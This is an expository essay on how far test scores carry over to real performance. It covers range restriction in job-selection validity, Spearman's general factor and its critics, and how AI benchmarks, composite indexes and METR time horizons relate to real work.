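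Campbell recognised exceptions to his law. He thought the US census and the cost-of-living index had largely escaped corruption, and he wanted researchers to find out why. He suggested that the census had escaped because politicians had made little use of it until recently. This can't explain the cost-of-living index, which he listed among the figures regularly used in political decisions.

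## Whether high scores carry over to work outside the test

Employers have used mental tests to choose workers for about a century, and psychologists have often checked whether people with high scores are better at the job. A typical check compares workers' scores on a cognitive test, which covers reasoning much as an IQ test does, with their supervisors' ratings. Psychologists call the correlation between scores and ratings the test's *validity* for that job. A high validity means that people with higher scores tend to do the job better than people with lower scores, but both groups might do it badly.

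The best-known estimate of the correlation between general mental ability test scores and job performance is 0.51, from Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). It applies to jobs of medium complexity and comes from US government studies of more than 32,000 workers in 515 jobs. The estimates ranged from 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs to 0.23 for completely unskilled ones.

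Later estimates are lower. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reexamined much of the same evidence in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and estimated 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports 0.22 for 153 samples of 40,740 people in total, all from this century.

Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for what such differences are worth to an employer:

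gain per hire per year = validity × SD of workers' output × average z of those hired

For a job that pays $40,000, they estimate the standard deviation of yearly output at $16,000 or more. An employer who hires the top-scoring half of applicants gets people whose test scores average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The table compares hiring this way with hiring at random. Its middle column gives the chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants is also the better worker, assuming scores and performance follow bell curves.

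| Validity | Higher scorer is the better worker | Gain per hire per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 67% | $6,500 |
| 0.31 | 60% | $4,000 |
| 0.22 | 57% | $2,800 |

Even a test with the lowest figure is useful to a firm that hires hundreds of people, though it is little better than a coin toss for choosing between two applicants.

### Correcting for the people who were not hired

Researchers calculated all three of these correlations by adjusting the ones they observed. In the studies behind the 0.51, the average observed correlation was 0.28. Psychologists first adjust for unreliable ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Dividing 0.28 by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which Hunter took to be 0.60, gives 0.36. Most psychologists accept this step.

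The dispute is about *range restriction*. Researchers can only rate the work of people who got the job. If those people have similar test scores, the scores can't account for much of the difference in their work, even if the test would have separated good applicants from bad ones.

Suppose the correlation among the people hired is 0.25, and applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much as theirs. Let performance among the hires have a variance of 1. The test accounts for 0.25², or 0.0625, and everything else for 0.9375. The correction assumes that a test point is worth as much among applicants as among hires, and that everything else varies by the same amount. The test's part then grows by 1.5², to 0.1406, and the total variance to 1.0781. The test now accounts for 13.0% of the variance, and the square root of 0.130 is 0.36. In general, if r is the correlation among hires and U is the ratio of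 the two standard deviations,

corrected r = U × r ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

The same ratio of 1.5 turns the 0.36 from the government studies into about 0.50, close to Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51.

The formula is undisputed, but the researchers had no scores for the applicants. Hunter substituted the spread of scores among workers from all the jobs combined, which gave a U of 1.5. Sackett and colleagues consider this far too high. About 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and their employers had not seen the scores when hiring them. If a firm hires the top 30% on an interview that correlates at 0.50 with the test, the hires' test scores still vary 90% as much as the applicants', so U is only about 1.1. U could reach 1.5 only if firms had hired very selectively on something almost identical to the test. In 264 later studies run the same way, U was 1.06. Sackett and colleagues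 therefore left range restriction uncorrected, preferring a slight underestimate to a large overestimate.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, answer that the test's manual reports the spread of scores in every sample and that Hunter's ratio came from those data. Workers in a job may have similar scores for reasons other than hiring, since some fail probation and others are promoted. Ones and Viswesvaran accept that applicants for a particular job vary about 10% less than the whole workforce. That lowers U from 1.5 to 1.35, and the formula then gives 0.46.

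Their reply is strong on the older studies, because a measured spread should count for more than a calculated one. But it doesn't explain the 1.06 in the later studies. A validity between 0.31 and 0.46 seems reasonable for the jobs of that period. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett's team endorses the correction when researchers have the information they need, so the two sides mostly disagree about what to do when that information is missing. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, also objects that the 0.31 doesn't account for job complexity. That matters to anyone hiring engineers, because an average over all jobs includes the simple ones, where the tests predict least.

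The low figure for this century may have a different cause. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, analysed 649 correlations from four periods. In their most extreme comparison, the correlation between test scores and performance fell from 0.65 to 0.16, so the share of variance in performance that the test accounted for fell from 42.3% to 2.6%. They attribute the decline to education. Employers now ask for degrees, so the applicants for a given job are already similar before they are tested, and correcting for range restriction makes little difference in about 75% of cases. If this is right, cognitive ability may matter as much at work as it ever did, but employers learn less from testing applicants for it.

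Psychologists still disagree about how much weight employers should give cognitive ability tests. Woods and Patterson (2024), in *A critical review of the use of cognitive ability testing for selection*, argue that employers should give the tests less weight in graduate hiring now and use suitable alternatives later. Several of Sackett's critics together defend the tests in Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

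### What counts as doing the job well

Almost all of these figures depend on supervisors' ratings. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) reexamined a separate set of studies that Hunter had collected, some of which measured performance by watching people do set tasks. Cognitive test scores correlated at 0.49 with these hands-on results but at only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Both figures are corrected for unreliability but not for range restriction, so the disputed correction for range restriction does not explain the gap.

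Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, describe one such task, in which a soldier repairs a broken radio while a trained observer ticks off the steps. They point out that nearly everyone tries hard when watched. A supervisor's rating covers months of ordinary work, including effort and helpfulness, which cognitive tests predict less well. Ratings are also flawed, because supervisors see only part of the work and may have favourites. In the data Cucina and Hayes report, ratings correlated at only about 0.20 with performance in work simulations.

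The validity of a cognitive test depends partly on which outcome an employer cares about. The test predicts both outcomes better than chance, which gives some support to the view that ranking and prediction justify a measure. But a single number for "job performance" doesn't show the difference between the two outcomes.

The validity of cognitive tests also varies widely between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate that it lies between about 0.13 and 0.49 in 80% of settings. They found higher average validities for methods closer to the job, such as structured interviews (0.42), in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, and tests of job knowledge (0.40). Under the old estimates, dropping the cognitive test from a set of six methods reduced their combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46, but under the new ones it falls only from 0.61 to 0.56. Cucina and Hayes reply that job-knowledge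 tests correlate at about 0.50 with cognitive tests, so an employer who switches to them is still testing cognitive ability to some extent.

### New photographs for old benchmarks

In 2019 the AI researchers Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They collected about 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then ran existing models on them.

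Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the old one, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Each point of improvement on the old pictures went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.1 on the new ImageNet pictures. The most recent models therefore gained more on the new pictures than on the old. The opposite would be expected if builders had mainly been exploiting quirks of the old test sets, so this result is further evidence against the unconditional form of Goodhart's law.

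The new pictures seem to have been slightly harder. For ImageNet, Recht's team tried to match the old set's level of agreement among the online workers who checked the labels. When the team required more agreement, accuracy fell by only about 3 points. On the pictures that workers agreed on most, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original set. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later found a statistical bias in the matching, and after correcting it they could explain all but 3.6 points of an average fall of 11.7.

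The mathematical guarantee for a hidden test set assumes that old and new items are random draws from the same population. The rebuilt ImageNet shows that this condition is hard to meet, even for a careful team trying to copy the original. A claim that a model labels 80% of photographs correctly therefore depends on how the photographs were selected, and few readers know those details.

Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt took the check further with ImageNot, the dataset designed to be unlike ImageNet. It matches ImageNet only in size, and its pictures come from a noisy crawl of the web. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. This strongly supports Hardt's defence of rankings, but only for designs, since every model learned the new categories from the same new pictures. Someone with a large collection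 of medical scans could use the ImageNet ranking to choose a design to train, but not to choose a finished model to buy.

Hardt doesn't extend this defence to benchmarks that combine many tasks. One reason, which he gives in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top models. For example, suppose a leaderboard ranks models by how often they beat the others. Model A beats model B on the first two of three tasks, so A leads. Then two weaker models join. They lose to both A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A has now won six of its nine comparisons and B has won seven, so B leads, although neither model has changed.

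A questionnaire may also rank language models differently than their behavior would. According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had written for people. They compared how the models ranked on the questionnaires with how they ranked on related tasks, and concluded that the questionnaires did not carry over to language models.

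### Code that passes and advice that fails

SWE-bench Verified gives AI agents real faults to repair in open-source software and counts a repair as correct if it passes automated tests. In practice, a project's maintainers also decide whether to accept a change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in March 2026 in which four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted.

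The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them had previously been accepted. METR divided each AI system's approval rate by this figure, so a system with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, for reasons including poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. On average, the approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

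This finding mainly concerns the absolute level of scores. Approval rates also rose from older models to newer ones, though apparently more slowly than benchmark scores. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human programmer, had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so subtracting 24 points from today's scores would not reliably predict approval. The result supports the view that a score is evidence only for the interpretations someone has validated. Passing the tests was good evidence that a change fixed the reported fault, but much weaker evidence that the project could use it.

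Medical trials have found a different gap. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

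When the researchers gave the case descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The people using the models often left out important details or failed to identify the right suggestion in the model's answer. Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients had predicted these failures.

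Doctors have had trouble using the models too. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers used GPT-4 without a physician, it scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who had only their usual resources.

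A model's exam score can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to how well people do with its help. These trials measure how well a person and a model do together, which the exam never measured, but they give little guidance on which model is best. The models are also old by now, and the gap between exam scores and people's results depends on how people use the models. In Nairobi, Penda Health and OpenAI studied 39,849 patient visits. In some of them, a tool based on GPT-4o checked the clinician's notes and warned of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. They didn't have to know what to ask, which may be why the tool helped them when a chatbot had not helped the British participants.

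### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring useful work directly. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

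The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. Leading models were then scoring close to 90% on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, so exam scores were almost useless for predicting how much paid work an agent could finish. The agents' scores on the index were also too close together to rank them. By November 2026, Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 41.3% for it, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the standard error of the top score is about 3 points, so the new lead is far too large to be explained by luck in the choice of projects.

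The index supports the call for validation because it shows how much performance on an exam can differ from performance on a job. But finished projects increased sixteenfold in about a year, which is hard to explain if rising benchmark scores reflected only training for the test. The index counts each project as a success or a failure, so an agent that does 80% of the work well gets no credit. This scoring may have hidden some progress in 2025 and made the later rise look more sudden.

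Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmarks can overstate what a model can do in such a job. Benchmark builders often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, without comparing them with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch instead graded the work by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In the first round, held in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They were also close on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, with scores of 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

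The next round went differently. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The two newest models were roughly level at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

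The failure to meet the standard concerns absolute performance, while the 17-point gap concerns ranking. The gap counts against relying on the index to choose between these two models for this work, but it does not show that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. In the same month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, though they found it weak at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. Which model ranks first can therefore depend on which tasks are chosen, and this lends support to the view that a number's authority is partly that of whoever chose the tasks.

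Range restriction may also help explain the November result. Comparing two models at the top of an index is like comparing two people who have already been hired. Suppose that, among leading models, the index correlates at only 0.25 with the quality of their work, and that scores on the index vary five times as much across all models as they do among the leaders. The formula used for job applicants would then put the correlation across all models at 0.79. The lower figure applies when a company is choosing between the top two, so it would learn more from giving both models a sample of its own work than from comparing their index scores.

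## Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

IQ tests and Epoch's index both combine results on many different tasks into a single number, which people usually read as the amount of some general ability. Being able to calculate this number is little evidence that the ability exists, because averaging many tests reduces the effect of luck either way. The argument that the ability exists began with correlations among schoolchildren's marks.

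### Spearman's common function

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist who had been an army officer, studied children at a village school and boys at a preparatory school. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared their marks with their teachers' opinions of them and with their skill at telling apart musical notes, shades and weights. At the preparatory school, the correlations were:

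| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, and the numbers almost always get smaller from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman explained this by supposing that each activity depends partly on one common function and partly on something specific to that activity. In his explanation, classics depends on the common function most and music least.

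In modern notation, a person's standardised score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

where g is the common function (the *general factor*), λᵢ is the test's loading on it, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

rᵢⱼ = λᵢ × λⱼ

Suppose three tests have correlations of 0.56 (tests 1 and 2), 0.48 (tests 1 and 3) and 0.42 (tests 2 and 3). Multiplying the two that involve test 1 and dividing by the other one leaves λ₁²:

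λ₁² = 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

The loading of test 1 is therefore 0.8, and the same steps give 0.7 for test 2 and 0.6 for test 3. Squaring the loadings shows that the general factor accounts for 64%, 49% and 36% of the variance in the three tests.

This calculation doesn't test the theory, because three unknown loadings can nearly always reproduce three positive correlations. Adding a fourth test makes the theory falsifiable. If the fourth test correlates at 0.40 with test 1, its loading must be 0.5, and its correlations with tests 2 and 3 should then be 0.35 and 0.30.

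Spearman's own figures fit the model of one general ability fairly well. Four activities can be split into two pairs in three ways. Under the model, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other should give the same product for all three splits. For English, mathematics, pitch and music, the products are 0.26, 0.28 and 0.23.

Spearman then corrected for errors of measurement. At the village school, ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.38 with the sensory tests and at 0.55 with each other, and the sensory tests correlated at 0.25 with each other. Dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) gives slightly more than 1. Spearman concluded that what the ratings had in common was the same as what the sensory tests had in common. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, but the correction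 raised this to 1.00, as it should have.

The formula works when errors are random, but it also magnifies chance variation in small samples and can therefore produce an impossible correlation above 1. The key comparison with pitch used only 22 boys. In a sample that size, an observed correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.85. Spearman thought his law needed far more evidence.

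Psychologists have found positive correlations in test after test, but the evidence does not support a single general factor as the only one the tests share. Even in 1904, scores in Latin translation and Latin grammar shared something that scores in French did not. Researchers later found many such groups of related tests. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes wide agreement that abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top.

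### The same correlations without a single cause

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, used dice to show that Spearman's pattern can appear without a general factor. In Thomson's theory, the mind has many small processes, and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they happen to draw on some of the same ones.

Imagine 1,000 independent processes that vary equally from person to person. One test uses 640 of them at random and another uses 490, so on average they share about 314. The correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

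r = 314 ÷ √(640 × 490) = 0.56

A third test that uses 360 processes will correlate with the others at about 0.48 and 0.42. These correlations match the earlier example, so a factor analysis would again give loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Here a test's loading shows only how many processes it uses, and no single process influences more than a tiny part of any score.

The 2014 defence of Boring's definition mentioned another possibility, that abilities strengthen each other as a child develops. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more of a lesson, for example, and the lesson teaches more words. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, turned this idea, which they call *mutualism*, into a mathematical model. In a simplified version with three abilities, each one ends up at

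x₁ = K₁ + 0.2 × (x₂ + x₃)

and likewise for x₂ and x₃. K₁ is the level the first ability would reach without help, and the other two each add a fifth of their own level. Solving the three equations makes x₁ proportional to 4K₁ + K₂ + K₃, x₂ to K₁ + 4K₂ + K₃, and so on. If the K values are unrelated and vary equally, each ability has a variance of 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 in these units, and any two have a covariance of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The correlation is 9 ÷ 18, or 0.5, although the abilities started out with nothing in common.

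All three accounts can produce the same correlations between scores from a single sitting, so those correlations can't settle which is right. Evidence about development helps more. Young people with larger vocabularies go on to gain more in reasoning with patterns, and those who reason better gain more vocabulary, which mutualism predicts and a fixed general ability does not. But programmes that train adults' working memory usually improve performance on similar tasks and do little for reasoning, so mutual support may be weak or may matter mainly in childhood. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, want researchers to combine the study of how thinking works with the study of how people differ, and studies of development and training are one way to do this.

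### Gould's charge

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on the general factor in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accepted that the tests correlate, but argued that psychologists had mistaken a summary of correlations for a thing in the head, an error called *reification*, and had then treated it as inherited and used it to rank people. Spearman's writing gives this charge some support. In 1904 he referred cautiously to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", but he later speculated that g was a kind of mental energy.

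Gould also argued that the general factor depends on how the analyst chooses to describe the data. Suppose there are two verbal and two spatial tests, where tests of the same kind correlate at 0.6 and tests of different kinds at 0.3. One analyst can use a general factor plus a verbal and a spatial factor, with each test loading 0.55 on the general factor and 0.55 on the factor for its own kind. Another analyst can use only a verbal and a spatial factor, with each test loading 0.77 on its own factor, and let the two factors correlate at 0.5. Both descriptions reproduce the correlations exactly. In the 1930s, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone preferred descriptions without a general factor, and Gould agreed with him.

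Psychometricians replied that the two-factor description only moves the general factor to a higher level, where it would explain why verbal and spatial ability correlate at 0.5. Thurstone himself eventually allowed for a general factor at that level. John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data in 1993, found a general factor together with narrower ones. The choice of tests also seems to matter less than Gould's argument suggests. Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared three test batteries taken by the same 436 adults and found in 2004 that the batteries' general factors correlated at 0.99 or more.

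Arthur Jensen, a psychologist whose claims about heredity and race Gould was attacking, replied that every science proposes things nobody can see and then looks for evidence of them. That is a fair defence of proposing a general ability, but factor analysis doesn't supply the evidence. The same broad pattern keeps appearing across test batteries, but Thomson's processes would also produce it if each battery sampled enough of them. Gould was right that a factor need not be a cause. Under Borsboom's causal definition of validity, an IQ test measures general intelligence only if a single cause of the scores exists.

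### Whether ability is a quantity

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, raised an objection that would stand even if everyone agreed that general intelligence exists. Psychologists assign numbers to it as if it came in amounts, like length. The length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths, so it makes sense to say that one difference in length is twice another. Nobody has shown that differences in intelligence add up in this way. People might simply be more or less intelligent, with no fact about how much more.

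Test scores alone don't show whether an ability is a quantity. If three people score 10, 20 and 30, the steps between them look equal, but squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which keeps the people in the same order and makes the steps unequal. Michell blames Stevens, the Harvard operationist, for psychologists' failure to investigate whether their attributes were quantities. In 1946 Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals according to rules. Psychologists were already measuring by that definition, so they had little reason to check. Michell called psychometrics a pathological science because psychometricians had assumed that their attributes were quantities without testing this, and had hidden that they hadn't tested it.

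The assumption can be tested. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to look for amounts in an attribute that nobody can lay end to end. Suppose success on an item depends on the sum of a person's ability, A, and the item's easiness, E. For three people and three items, if

A₂ + E₁ ≥ A₁ + E₂ and A₃ + E₂ ≥ A₂ + E₃

then adding the two lines and cancelling A₂ and E₂ gives

A₃ + E₁ ≥ A₁ + E₃

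Each line ranks two people's chances on particular items, so researchers can check the ranking against results without assuming any scale. If the first two comparisons hold and the last one fails, ability and easiness don't combine as amounts.

Luck affects real answers a lot, which makes such checks hard to carry out. Most psychometricians instead use *item response theory*, which models the chance of a right answer as a smooth curve that depends on ability and difficulty. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell in 2004 that the assumption is explicit in these models and that the models can fail to fit the data, but Michell was unconvinced. The equal steps in these models come from the assumed shape of the curve, and other shapes that stretch the scale may fit about as well.

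Those who justify measures by ranking and prediction can answer that a school choosing pupils for extra help doesn't need to know whether the gap between IQs of 70 and 85 equals the gap between 100 and 115. This justifies using scores to rank and predict, but it doesn't support claims about how large a difference is or how fast an ability is growing, the claims people most often make about AI.

### General factors in language models

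Researchers have run Spearman's analysis on language models, with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects. They find the same positive correlations, often stronger. Kearns summarises three early studies. Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023 and found three factors and an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models in 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.73, with one factor accounting for 65.6% of the variance. They had tried to fit the separate abilities of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but the data did not support them. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed 77 models on seven benchmarks and found that the largest component accounted for about 80% of the variance.

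*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

Older pupils do better at nearly everything, so testing all ages together raises the correlations between subjects. Spearman adjusted for age to remove this effect. Model size may affect these figures in the same way, because larger language models usually do better on most tasks. Language models also differ far more than pupils do, and some have hundreds of times as many adjustable numbers (parameters) as others.

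Kearns therefore argued that the general factor in such studies is often a proxy for model size. In Kearns's analysis of 19 tasks from a public leaderboard, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after controlling for size. The dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the tasks, and size accounted for a little under half of the variance in that factor. Size explains much of the general factor, but models of the same size still tend to be good or bad at many tasks at once. They may differ in the quality of their training data, for instance.

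Kearns also offers a model that includes size and has no dominant factor. Its two largest factors account for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But unlike the simple model, it also converts percentages to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. When Kearns converted the scores without including size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The change of scale therefore seems to have removed the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. Michell's objection matters in practice here because nobody knows whether equal steps in ability correspond to equal steps in percentages or in log-odds.

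*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes eight skills, only one of which, truthfulness and following instructions, clearly correlated with model size. These skills are harder to reconcile with a general factor, but they aren't good evidence that language models lack one. The analysis used varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and makes each test depend mainly on one of them, as far as possible. This method tends to spread a general factor across the others, as Thurstone's descriptions did. The eight skills may still be useful for choosing a model for a particular job.

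Even a strong general factor wouldn't show that models have general intelligence in the human sense. Developers train a new model on more text, code and mathematics at the same time, so all of its scores go up together. A model trained only on chess might get better at chess without improving on other tests.

### An index and a definition

Epoch AI combines benchmarks with a form of item response theory. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives model m a capability C and benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

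score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If α is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 27% when it is one unit below, and 88% when it is two units above. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. No model has to be tested on every benchmark, so the index can link an old model tested on easy benchmarks to a new one tested only on hard ones. Researchers can then follow progress after each benchmark saturates.

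The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on the IQ scale. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The spacing between scores depends on the assumed curve. The formula also has only one C for each model, so it can't represent a model that is better at research and worse at programming. Models with the same index score can therefore perform very differently at work, as Epoch found when it tried them on its own staff's tasks.

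In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU, and a large group of colleagues proposed a measure that keeps the abilities separate for longer before combining them into one score. *A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, adapted human tests of them for AI, and made each ability worth 10 points.

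| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. Most exams would not reveal this gap because their questions contain everything needed to answer them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% in total and still be held back by something like amnesia.

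The equal weights don't come from the theory, which is based on correlations among people's test scores. Those correlations don't determine how many points memory should be worth. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, instead of averaging them, would give GPT-5 a total of zero. That may be too low for a model that could already do a lot of useful work, but it fits the idea that a general intelligence shouldn't lack any major ability. The human theory may also divide a model's abilities incorrectly, an issue on which Freiesleben disagrees with Sühr and colleagues.

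### Benchmarks as voters

Combining benchmarks into one ranking resembles an election in which each benchmark votes by ranking the models. Elections with three or more candidates can go wrong in a way the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose three benchmarks rank three models as follows:

| Benchmark | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
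| Law | B | C | A |
| Translation | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on two of the three benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so whichever model we call best, another beats it on most of the benchmarks.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy, for every possible set of rankings, three requirements that seem reasonable. If benchmarks are the voters and models are the candidates, the requirements are that the overall ranking puts A above B whenever every benchmark does, that the order of A and B does not depend on where a third model ranks, and that no single benchmark always decides the result. The leaderboard where two weak newcomers reversed the order of the top models broke the second requirement.

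Averaging the scores avoids Arrow's result because it uses the size of each lead as well as the order. But it only makes sense if a point on one benchmark is worth as much as a point on another. Suppose model A scores 60% on a hard benchmark and 95% on an easy one, while model B scores 70% and 88%. B leads on average, by 79% to 77.5%. A leads if we average log-odds instead, by 1.68 to 1.42, because going from 88% to 95% removes more than half of the remaining errors. The scores alone don't determine which gain is bigger, so whoever combines them has to decide.

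A strong general factor would make these problems rare. If all the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, every sensible rule for combining them would give that order. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt found in 2024 that the more the rankings differ across a benchmark's tasks, the more its overall ranking changes when someone adds irrelevant models. A benchmark that covers many skills therefore tends to have a less stable ranking than one that covers a single skill. These problems are probably worst among the leading models, which are so similar in general capability that their particular strengths determine the order.

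### A scale in hours

METR, the nonprofit that had maintainers review AI-written code, has tried to avoid arbitrary points by measuring AI against human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, so it had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert nearly two hours, though the model itself might work for much less time or much more. Across successive models, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

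To find a horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, has the model try each task several times, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, a model has an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour one. The same curve gives an *80% time horizon*, the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success, of about 1.2 hours. That figure is more useful to people who need reliable work, but METR (2026) explained in a January note on the limits of time horizons that the curve doesn't give a fully independent estimate of it.

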